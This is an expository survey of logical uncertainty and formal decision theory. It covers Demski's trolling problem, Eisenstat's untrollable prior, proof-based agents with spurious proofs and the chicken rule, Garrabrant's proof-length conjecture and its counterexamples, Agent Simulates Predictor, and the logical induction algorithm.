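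Somebody suggested to Demski that the reasoner should take into account how the troll selects theorems. If a friend picks balls out of a pit to show you, what you learn about the colours depends on how the friend picks them. Demski did not find a good way to model this. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy. Even if each theorem lowers the odds by only a tenth instead of half, 66 theorems reduce them to less than a thousandth of their starting value.

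### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem. Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It uses the random draws of Demski's 2012 prior with two changes. First, a new sentence must be consistent with the earlier ones only in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this with truth tables, so it can compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy. Second, Eisenstat treats the sequence of draws as the order in which theorems arrive. When the reasoner learns its nth theorem, it conditions on that sentence being the nth draw, which is more specific than the sentence being true.

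In the pool of four sentences, this makes the two kinds of update agree. If "A implies B" arrives first, the remaining draws are the same as if it were an axiom, so A has probability 3/8 either way. Conditioning only on the implication being true gives 1/3, because it discards every case in which A is true and B is false, which is half the cases in which A is true. When the implication arrives first, drawing A forces B to be true, so A loses only the cases in which "not B" is drawn before it.

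The limit on trolling follows in one step. Let μ(x) be the chance of drawing x from the original distribution. As long as the theorems so far leave x open, the next draw is x with probability at least μ(x), and "not x" with probability at least μ(not x). Therefore

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x),

whichever theorems the reasoner has seen.

A simplified calculation allows a comparison with the coin-toss prior. A and "not A" each have a 1/4 chance of being drawn, B₁ and its negation 1/8 each, B₂ and its negation 1/16 each, and so on, with all other sentences left out. A troll shows first that A implies B₁, then that A implies B₂, then that A implies B₃.

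| Theorems shown | A under the coin-toss prior | A under Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| A implies B₁ | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| also A implies B₂ | 20% | 38.0% |
| also A implies B₃ | 11.1% | 36.3% |
| all further ones, in the limit | 0% | 34.7% |

The troll has to use less and less likely sentences, so each theorem has a smaller effect. The belief settles at half the natural logarithm of 2, about 34.7%, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 25%.

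Beliefs under Eisenstat's prior converge in whatever order the theorems arrive. If theorems eventually settle x, its probability goes to 0 or 1. For an x that they never settle, a reader's comment under Demski's post gives a short proof. It starts with a finite set of sentences that includes x and is so large that all sentences outside it have, in total, less than half a percent of x's chance of being drawn. Then, with a probability above 99.5%, further draws will settle x before they add any sentence from outside the set. Apart from that half a percent, the belief in x depends only on which combinations of truth values remain possible within the set. A set of k sentences has at most 2^k combinations, and theorems can only rule combinations out, so after some point they rule out no more. From then on the belief in x moves by at most one percentage point, and a large enough set makes this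 bound arbitrarily small.

By the same argument, the final beliefs depend on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order. If all theorems of Peano arithmetic arrive, the beliefs converge to fully coherent probabilities, even though the reasoner only checks propositional consistency.

### What the untrollable prior cannot learn

The guaranteed limits are useful for only a few sentences. The chances μ add up to 1, so fewer than a thousand sentences can have a chance above 0.1%. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that, for any such threshold, a troll may still swing the beliefs about all but finitely many sentences between the threshold and one minus the threshold, here between 0.1% and 99.9%. These sentences include nearly all statements about individual digits of π.

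Eisenstat's prior also requires the reasoner to know too much logic. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the prior does not allow uncertainty about long formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", even when checking them would take impractically long. Eells had objected to Garber's reasoner on the same grounds.

The most serious weakness of Eisenstat's prior, compared with a logical inductor, is in learning from patterns. Suppose a program prints a long list of sentences, and every one that the reasoner can check turns out to be a theorem. It would be sensible to trust the next sentence before a proof arrives. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, logical inductors learn to do this for any list of theorems that a program can generate in polynomial time, and they learn suitable frequencies for sequences that look random, such as the digits of π. Eisenstat's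 prior draws sentences subject only to propositional consistency, so it has no such rules to learn. The 2018 follow-up proposes drawing programs as well as sentences, and using each program as a rule for accepting or rejecting sentences until it fails. This repair is incomplete, because a rule that has worked so far may later reject both a sentence and its negation. The convergence proof for Eisenstat's prior also doesn't limit how long convergence can take, so a belief about a digit of π may stay poor until somebody computes the digit.

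## Proof length inside decision-making agents, 2009 to 2015

Wei Dai's 2009 updateless agent needs beliefs about what would follow from each of its possible outputs, but Dai left open where those beliefs should come from. Participants in the same online discussions soon proposed an agent that uses no probabilities and instead proves theorems about the consequences of its own actions. The length of a proof can then determine which theorem the agent finds first, and therefore what it does.

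### An agent that proves what its actions lead to

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an agent that acts on the universe from outside with one that is part of the universe. If the universe is deterministic, the second agent will do one particular thing, so it is hard to say what "choosing" means for it or what would have happened if it had done something else.

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, suggested an answer in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program that calls the agent's program and returns a utility, a number that says how good the result is for the agent. The agent can read the source code of both programs. It searches all proofs up to a maximum length for theorems of the form

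if the agent does a, then the utility is u,

and then does whichever a comes with the largest u.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once to fill the closed box and once to pay out. It is easy to prove from the world program's code alone that the utility is 1,000 if the agent takes both boxes and 1,000,000 if it takes only the closed box. The proofs don't need the agent's code because the same output determines both what goes in the closed box and which boxes the agent takes. The agent therefore takes only the closed box. If the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent instead, the agent can use the same method, but the proofs are longer because they have to show that the copy always gives the same output as the agent.

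It is odd that this works, because formal logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. The agent takes only the closed box, so "if it takes both boxes, the utility is 1,000" is true, but so is "if it takes both boxes, the utility is a billion". The agent would choose wrongly if its search found the second sentence.

A reader of the post explained why it doesn't. Suppose the search found two different utilities for the same action. Taking the action would then imply a contradiction, from which anything follows, so with a few more steps the search would also find that the action leads to some enormous utility. The agent would therefore take the action, making the premise true, and the axioms would have led from a truth to a contradiction. This cannot happen if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true sentences. The agent cannot use this argument to work out in advance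 that it will take the closed box, because the argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

The argument supports the theorem that the agent acts on, because the agent makes its premise true. It gives much less support to theorems about the actions the agent rejects. Another reader imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, with an agent that uses a module for judging probabilities instead of proofs. The module assigns 99% probability to action 1 yielding 1 and to action 2 yielding 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditional statements are now true, so checking them against the facts would reveal no error in the module.

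### Löb's theorem and the $5 bill

Löb's theorem, a result on what a theory can prove about its own proofs, undermines the hope that an agent is safer if it accepts only proofs. For any sentence X, if Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves X, then X is true", then it also proves X. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove this statement only for the sentences that it proves anyway. If X is 0 = 1, the statement amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

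In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built an agent that takes the $5 because of a valid proof. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) This agent receives a proof from a separate program, the searcher, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that no alternative to some action is better, the agent takes that action. The searcher goes through all possible proofs, but it will accept only a proof of the following sentence, X:

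if the agent takes the $5, its utility is 5, and if it does not, its utility is at most 5.

X is provable, although its second half looks false because taking the $10 would yield 10. Suppose that X has a proof. The searcher will eventually find it and give it to the agent, which will verify it, take the $5 and get a utility of 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X has a proof, X is true. This argument uses only the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves X outright, so the searcher finds the proof and the agent takes the $5.

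Every step of the proof is valid and every axiom is true. Decision theorists call such a proof spurious because only the bad choice it causes makes it correct. cousin_it credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger. In a comment, Vladimir Nesov traced it to the fact that the searcher accepts no other proof. A normal search might first find the natural proof, that taking the $10 yields 10, and the agent would act on it. A proof of X would then no longer guarantee that the agent takes the $5, so the step from "X has a proof" to "X is true" would fail and Löb's theorem would not apply.

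### The order of the search

An agent might try to avoid spurious proofs by looking at short proofs first. In the plain 5-and-10 problem, the natural proof is very short because one can read it off the world's code. But cousin_it considers a world that runs a long computation before paying out the $10. The natural proof has to follow that computation, while the spurious proof ignores this branch of the program and stays about the same length. If the spurious proof has 10,000 symbols and the computation adds a million symbols to the natural one, an agent that favours actions with short proofs may take the $5. If the computation leads to a payment of $0 instead, the agent may take the $5 because of the same spurious proof, although $5 is then the better choice.

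The discussion below the post did not settle whether a suitably designed world could always mislead a search by proof length. One reader proposed several such worlds but could not show, for most of them, that the search would find the spurious proof first, and cousin_it questioned a step in the most developed attempt. The outcome depends on the order in which the search finds the proofs. A few months earlier, cousin_it had rejected a proposal to tell "silly" conditionals from serious ones by the length of their proofs, arguing that someone could tweak the formal system to make selected proofs longer. The two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic that rank the same pair of theorems in opposite orders show that the choice of axioms can change which proof is shorter even when nobody intends it.

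Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, order the search by outcome instead. Their agent starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to it. It takes the first action for which there is a proof, and moves on to the next-best outcome only if there is none for any action. In the 5-and-10 problem it starts with 10. If Peano arithmetic proved that taking the $5 yields 10, the agent would take the $5 and get 5, which would make the theorem false. Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, so there is no such proof. It does prove that taking the $10 yields 10, so the agent takes the $10. The agent never checks which actions lead to 5, so the sentence X cannot mislead it.

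No ordinary program can run this search, because looking for a proof that does not exist takes forever. The agent needs a halting oracle, which can tell whether a program ever stops. To find out whether a sentence has a proof, the agent asks the oracle about a program that goes through all proofs and stops when it reaches a proof of that sentence.

### The chicken rule

In 2011 cousin_it and Nesov used the same oracle for a different safeguard, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Otherwise it looks for a provable utility for each action and takes the one with the highest utility.

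A sound theory never triggers the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would take the $10, and the theorem would be false. The rule also prevents Peano arithmetic from proving two different utilities for the same action. In the 5-and-10 problem, Peano arithmetic proves that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, the two theorems would together imply that the agent does not take the $10, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Each action therefore has a single provable utility, the natural one. The agent takes the $10, and by the same reasoning it takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

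With the oracle, all that matters is whether a proof exists, so a spurious proof has no advantage from being short. The programmer also doesn't need to choose a maximum length, a choice cousin_it disliked in the 2010 agent because the description of the world doesn't determine what the maximum should be.

An agent without an oracle can still play chicken up to a proof-length limit, but spurious proofs can then mislead it in some cases. Suppose it first searches proofs of up to ten million symbols for one showing that it will not take some action, then searches proofs of up to one million symbols about utilities. If the second search found two different utilities for taking the $10, the two proofs could be combined into a proof, little more than two million symbols long, that the agent will not take the $10. The first search would have found that proof, so the agent is safe in this case. But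 if the world runs a computation that makes the natural proof of the $10's utility a billion symbols long, the agent may find a short spurious proof about the $10 and nothing within either limit that contradicts it, because the refutation would be as long as the natural proof.

Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that for a class of simple agents in a predictable universe, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best result. Löb's theorem suggests why. Suppose an agent does something other than action a whenever it sees a proof that it will not take a. The existence of such a proof then implies that the agent does not take a. If Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the agent does not take a, so the agent never takes a, however good the result would be.

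The search from best to worst outcome includes a version of the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent will not take action *a*, it would also prove that *a* leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false premise. The agent would then stop in the first round of its search and take either *a*, which is impossible if the theory is sound, or another action that leads to the best outcome. In the second case the agent does well, but its theorems about *a* are worthless. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that because this type of agent lacks an explicit chicken step, it may be undetermined what a rejected action would have led to.

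This becomes a problem when judging an agent from the outside. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that only outputs "Low". The available outputs are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the result is worth 3. A search that checks Med before High will therefore pick Med as the program's best option. The chicken rule cannot help, because the program under study doesn't follow it. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

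There are also doubts about applying the chicken rule to physical agents. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it, so someone with its brain scans can demonstrate that it will choose 5. If the agent responded to such demonstrations by doing the opposite, it would gain when shown that it would take the $5 and lose when shown that it would take the $10. The rule is harmless for the formal agent only because a sound theory never proves that the agent will refrain from an action, and brain scans offer no similar guarantee.

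### The proof-length conjecture

Neither the chicken rule nor the oracle explains what makes a statement about an untaken action correct. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such statements counterpossibles, because their premises are logically impossible. In May 2015, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could pick out at least some of the correct ones. Let φ be a sentence such as "the agent takes action 1" and ψ a possible consequence. The conjecture holds that

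if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true.

Proofs of "φ implies ψ" and "φ implies not ψ" can be combined to refute φ. Conversely, any refutation of φ yields a proof of "φ implies not ψ" with a few extra symbols. When "φ implies ψ" has a short proof, the condition therefore roughly requires that this proof be much shorter than any proof that the agent does not take the action. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the rules give a quick proof that the closed box is empty if the agent takes both boxes, while proving that the agent will not take both may require following its whole deliberation. In terms of timing, the conjecture is that a reasoner can trust what it can learn about an action before it learns that the action will not happen.

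Garrabrant left the conjecture informal, without defining "much shorter" or "what would really happen" or specifying a formal system. It gives only a sufficient condition, so a genuine consequence might have a long proof. Participants nicknamed it the "trolljecture", according to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. It looked too simple to be true, but at first nobody could find a good counterexample.

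### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample and gave a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent has two actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

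Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 0, even though it seems obvious that action 1 would yield 10, since Peano arithmetic is consistent. The proof starts by assuming the opposite, that the agent takes action 1 and the utility is not 0.

1. The utility would be 0 if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 10".
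3. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists and that the agent reacts to it, so it also proves "the agent takes action 1".
4. From these two theorems it follows that the utility is 10. Being consistent, Peano arithmetic therefore does not prove "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 0".
5. This means that one can add the starting assumption to Peano arithmetic without getting a contradiction.

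So adding the starting assumption to Peano arithmetic gives a theory that proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The assumption therefore contradicts Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 implies a utility of 0.

Peano arithmetic cannot prove that action 1 implies a utility other than 0, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since there is a proof that action 1 implies a utility of 0 and none that it implies any other utility, the gap in proof length is as large as possible. Under the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and, by the same reasoning, Peano arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

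Eisenstat answers the objection that an absent proof has no length to compare by limiting the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. Peano arithmetic can now also prove that action 1 yields 10. This proof traces the agent's full run and shows that it takes action 2, so the premise that it takes action 1 is false. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must have more than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. A large enough n therefore makes the gap between the two proofs' lengths as large as desired. For example, raising n from a million to a billion multiplies the long proof's minimum length by a thousand, but log n by only 1.5.

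*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the fault in step 2, where the proof reasons back from action 1 to the successful search that caused it. Such reasoning is fine for working out what must be true given that something happened. For example, if the ground is wet, it has probably rained. But it doesn't follow that if someone poured water on the ground, it would have rained. Users of causal diagrams avoid this mistake by cutting the links between an event and its causes before working out its effects. Eisenstat points out that nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

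The counterexample refutes the claim that a much shorter proof is enough to make a consequence genuine, but it does not show that proof length is a bad measure of when a reasoner learns something. A reasoner working in Peano arithmetic can learn early that action 1 implies a utility of 0, and this theorem is true because the agent takes action 2. The example shows that the order in which theorems become available can differ from the order in which facts depend on each other, even when one proof is much shorter than the other.

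One could defend the conjecture by making it relative to what a reasoner knows. We are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but someone restricted to its axioms can't settle whether it is. That person should then also be unsure whether action 1 would yield 10 or 0. Eisenstat finds it surprising that the proof-length criterion gives the less plausible answer with certainty.

Fallenstein gave another counterexample, this one involving the chicken rule. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields 0. No such proof exists for an agent that follows the chicken rule, so the agent should take action 1. But Peano arithmetic proves that the agent would take action 1 only if the chicken rule forced it to, and therefore that action 1 implies a utility of 0, so the agent takes action 2. The rule keeps action 1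 logically possible, but only in scenarios where the rule has fired, and the payoff in this problem depends on whether it has.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes repairing the idea by adding the facts one cares about as premises, even if they contradict each other. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. Together they are inconsistent, so they imply every sentence, but some sentences have shorter proofs than others. A utility of 10 can be derived quickly from the world's code, while deriving any other utility requires going through the incompleteness theorem first. The proposal scores each sentence by comparing the length of its shortest proof with that of its negation, so a utility of 10 scores close to 1 and a utility of 0 scores close to 0. This gives the right answer here, and apparently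 in Fallenstein's example too. However, according to an update at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In all of these examples, the agent reasons alone. Proof length causes a different problem when a predictor also searches for proofs and its abilities differ from the agent's. The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides, rather than running the agent. The agent has much more computing power, so it can simulate the predictor in full and work out the forecast. It then treats the forecast as fixed and takes both boxes. A predictor that understands the agent well enough foresees this and leaves the closed box empty.

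*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) presents a formal model that it credits to Slepnev. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. It searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and stops if it proves that the agent takes one box or that the agent takes both. It fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent uses Peano arithmetic but can search proofs of any length. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds.

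The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can settle its result by writing out every step. There are two possibilities.

If the closed box is full, Peano arithmetic proves that it is full, and therefore that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof of this first, so it takes both boxes.

If the closed box is empty, Peano arithmetic proves that it is empty. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 and taking the closed box alone yields nothing. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff for either action, because it would act on that proof and the theorem would be false. So it takes both boxes again.

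Either way the agent takes both boxes. ZFC can prove this without any assumption about what is in the closed box, and the proof needs only about log N symbols, far fewer than the limit. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor swap abilities, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and the predictor searches Peano arithmetic without a limit. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because Peano arithmetic is sound. If the agent takes one box, Peano arithmetic proves it, because the agent's search is finite and can be written out as a proof. So the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is sound, the agent finds no proof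 of a payoff of $1,001,000, because that would require a wrong forecast. It therefore takes only the closed box and receives $1,000,000.

| | Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent takes | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor | Peano arithmetic, any length | ZFC, up to N symbols | both boxes | $1,000 |
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to N symbols | Peano arithmetic, any length | closed box only | $1,000,000 |

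The results do not depend on the particular limit N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives the ZFC reasoner a halting oracle, so it can consider ZFC proofs of any length. The other reasoner gets a more powerful oracle, which lets it use as an axiom any true statement of the form "every whole number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P. One such statement is that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent with the more powerful oracle again takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty, while the agent with the stronger axioms, those of ZFC, again gets the million.

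Being the better predictor is also a disadvantage in a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev. A human and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human cannot simulate the agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best it can do against a 9.

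A commenter on the formal model of Agent Simulates Predictor questions whether the agent makes a mistake. The agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's theory is consistent, and one could argue for taking both boxes against an unreliable predictor. The commenter still finds the agent's theorems worrying. Peano arithmetic proves that taking one box yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000, but an agent that did not know whether to trust the predictor should be able to prove neither. As in Eisenstat's example, the agent can prove a definite and implausible result about an action it does not take.

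### Length and strength as two clocks

If we measure time by the length of the agent's proofs in Peano arithmetic, the forecast comes before the choice. The agent can establish what the predictor did by tracing a finite search, and only then decides what to do. The predictor uses proofs in ZFC, and a proof of about log N symbols establishes that the agent takes both boxes. The choice therefore comes early enough, measured by the length of ZFC proofs, for the predictor to act on it. Each can thus treat the other's behaviour as something it learns before it acts.

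A reasoner's position therefore depends both on how long a proof it can find and on how much its axioms prove. The agent can find longer proofs than the predictor, but its axioms are weaker. By Gödel's speed-up theorem, stronger axioms can make up for a tighter limit on proof length. But no matter how much longer the agent searches, it will not find a proof that the forecast depends on its choice, because that would require axioms implying that the predictor's theory can be trusted.

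Stronger axioms alone would not help the agent either. If it used ZFC but could search proofs of any length, it could still follow the predictor's search to the end. The argument from the two possible contents of the box would still hold, so the agent would take both boxes. The predictor might no longer be able to prove this, since ZFC cannot prove its own soundness, but it would leave the closed box empty anyway without a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent wins in the version where it has both stronger axioms and a search too short to reveal what the predictor will do.

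## The day as a clock: logical induction, 2016

An agent that acts only on proofs has no opinion about a statement until it finds a proof. Eisenstat's prior gives every sentence a probability but cannot learn from patterns. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues constructed the logical inductor, a reasoner that gives every sentence a probability and also learns from patterns. It has one set of probabilities on day 1, a revised set on day 2, and so on, so one can ask what it believed about any logical fact on day n.

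### Theorems, prices and traders

A logical inductor gets its theorems from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list D_n of sentences on each day n. Each list contains all the earlier ones. In the standard example, D_n consists of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, so the process uses proof length as its clock. The process could also be, for example, a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

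On day n the inductor sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.

A trader is a program that bets at these prices. On day n it may run for a number of steps polynomial in n, and it must output a strategy, a formula that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the order. One possible strategy buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, in proportion to the gap between their prices. It can make money without any information about whether φ is true.

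Most of a trader's bets stay undecided for a long time, so the definition uses their value in every world that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A plausible world can be impossible. For example, a world in which the same digit of π is both even and odd can stay plausible until the deductive process lists a theorem that excludes it. As with Eisenstat's prior, truth tables are enough to check any finite set of sentences.

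A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10. Before then, the trader can lose at most $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. A logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents, because the trader would then gain 50 cents a day forever.

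Philosophers have long used a similar test, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Eells objected that a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make such a book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the test by considering only efficient bookmakers and allowing any loss that stays finite.

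### Nine days in a small market

Suppose that a slow program prints either 0 or 1 for each input. Let A be the statement that it prints 0 for input 7, and B the statement that it prints 1. On each day a trader buys

40 × (1 − P_n(A) − P_n(B))

shares of both A and B if the two prices add up to less than $1, and otherwise does nothing. The prices in this example are invented.

| Day | New in D_n | Price of A | Price of B | Shares of each bought | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
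|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 30¢ | 40¢ | 12 | −$8.40 | $15.60 |
| 2 | | 40¢ | 45¢ | 6 | −$13.50 | $22.50 |
| 3 | A or B | 45¢ | 55¢ | 0 | $4.50 | $22.50 |
| 4 | not both A and B | 60¢ | 40¢ | 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 5 | | 96¢ | 4¢ | 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 6 to 8 | | 97¢ | 3¢ | 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 9 | A | 99¢ | 1¢ | 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |

On the first two days, there is a plausible world in which A and B are both false, where the trader loses all $13.50 it has spent. The theorem "A or B" excludes that world on day 3. From then on, the trader's 18 pairs of shares are worth at least $18, although nothing yet shows what the program prints.

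A single gain of $4.50 does not violate the criterion. But if the inductor made the same mistake for input 8, input 9 and so on, a careful trader could collect these gains forever while limiting its possible losses. An inductor must therefore make such mistakes smaller or rarer over time.

### Three dates for one sentence

Three different dates could count as the time at which the inductor learns A.

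The listing date is the day on which A enters the deductive process, here day 9.

The settling date is the first day from which the price stays within a given tolerance of its final value. It is day 5 for a tolerance of five cents and day 9 for two cents.

The computation date is the day by which someone could have finished running the program. If the program needs 700 steps and a computer performs 100 steps a day, the computation date is day 7.

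The price can settle before the other two dates because some traders use rules of thumb. Suppose a trader has a quick rule that gave the right answer for inputs 1 to 6. On day 4 it buys ten shares of A at 60 cents each, risking $6. On day 9 the shares are worth $10. To avoid losing money to such traders, the inductor must move its prices toward what the rule predicts.

The dates can also come in other orders. The listing date may fall well after the computation date, because a proof that writes out every step of a computation is long. It may fall earlier if a short general proof shows that the program prints 0 for every odd input. A sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes never enters the list, and no computation settles it in Peano arithmetic, but its price still converges.

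Prices always settle because a trader could profit from endless swings. If the price of a sentence kept moving from below 20 cents to above 80 cents and back, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 60 cents each time and never risking more than 20 cents. This argument works for every deductive process, so someone who chooses the order of the theorems cannot keep an inductor's belief swinging between 0 and 1, as Demski's troll can with a coherent reasoner that conditions on each theorem. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1, refutable sentences at $0, and all other sentences strictly in between.

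The computation date requires a conversion between days and computing steps, which the definition of a logical inductor doesn't specify. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that one can select a sparse subset of an inductor's days, renumber them, and get an inductor that even traders with exponential running time cannot exploit. The prices on the selected days don't change, but each renumbered day corresponds to far more computing.

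### How the algorithm finds its prices

To satisfy the criterion, the algorithm must withstand infinitely many traders at once. It first lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. It runs each program up to its limit and ignores the program on any day when it produces no valid strategy. Every efficient trader appears in this list, and the kth trader starts trading on day k.

The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world, and stops the copy once it might have nothing left. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the algorithm adds the weighted copies together into one combined trader. The combined trader can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If some efficient trader could exploit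 the prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so. The combined trader would then also gain without limit, since its other parts can lose no more than $2 in total.

It remains to find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Consider a rule that changes the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy or sell at the current prices:

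new price = old price + shares bought − shares sold,

with anything below 0 replaced by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. The strategies are continuous, so this rule is continuous too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices which the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys a sentence only if it already costs $1, and sells one only if its price is already 0. Neither trade can make a profit in any world.

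An exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions, one after another, until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain by the end of any day is therefore less than $1.

These figures also limit what a single trader can win. The combined trader gains less than $1 and its other parts lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, this limit is $98,304, which is finite, as the criterion requires, but large enough to allow many mispriced sentences.

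Garrabrant and colleagues do not give the algorithm's running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call the running time "abysmal" and present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff's prior, rather than a practical tool.

*Logical Induction* also proves that no program can calculate settling dates in advance. Suppose a program could name, for any theorem φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then test whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a number b and a day, later than the date named for the margin 1/b, on which the price is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, only the proof search can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, its final price is below $1, so the price search eventually succeeds.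 The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

### Prices that run ahead of proofs

Although nobody can predict when the price of a given theorem will settle, there are guarantees for infinite sequences of sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list among the main consequences of the criterion that logical inductors outpace their deductive process. The basic result is provability induction. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be theorems such that a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. Then

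P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

If all the sentences are refutable instead, the prices go to 0.

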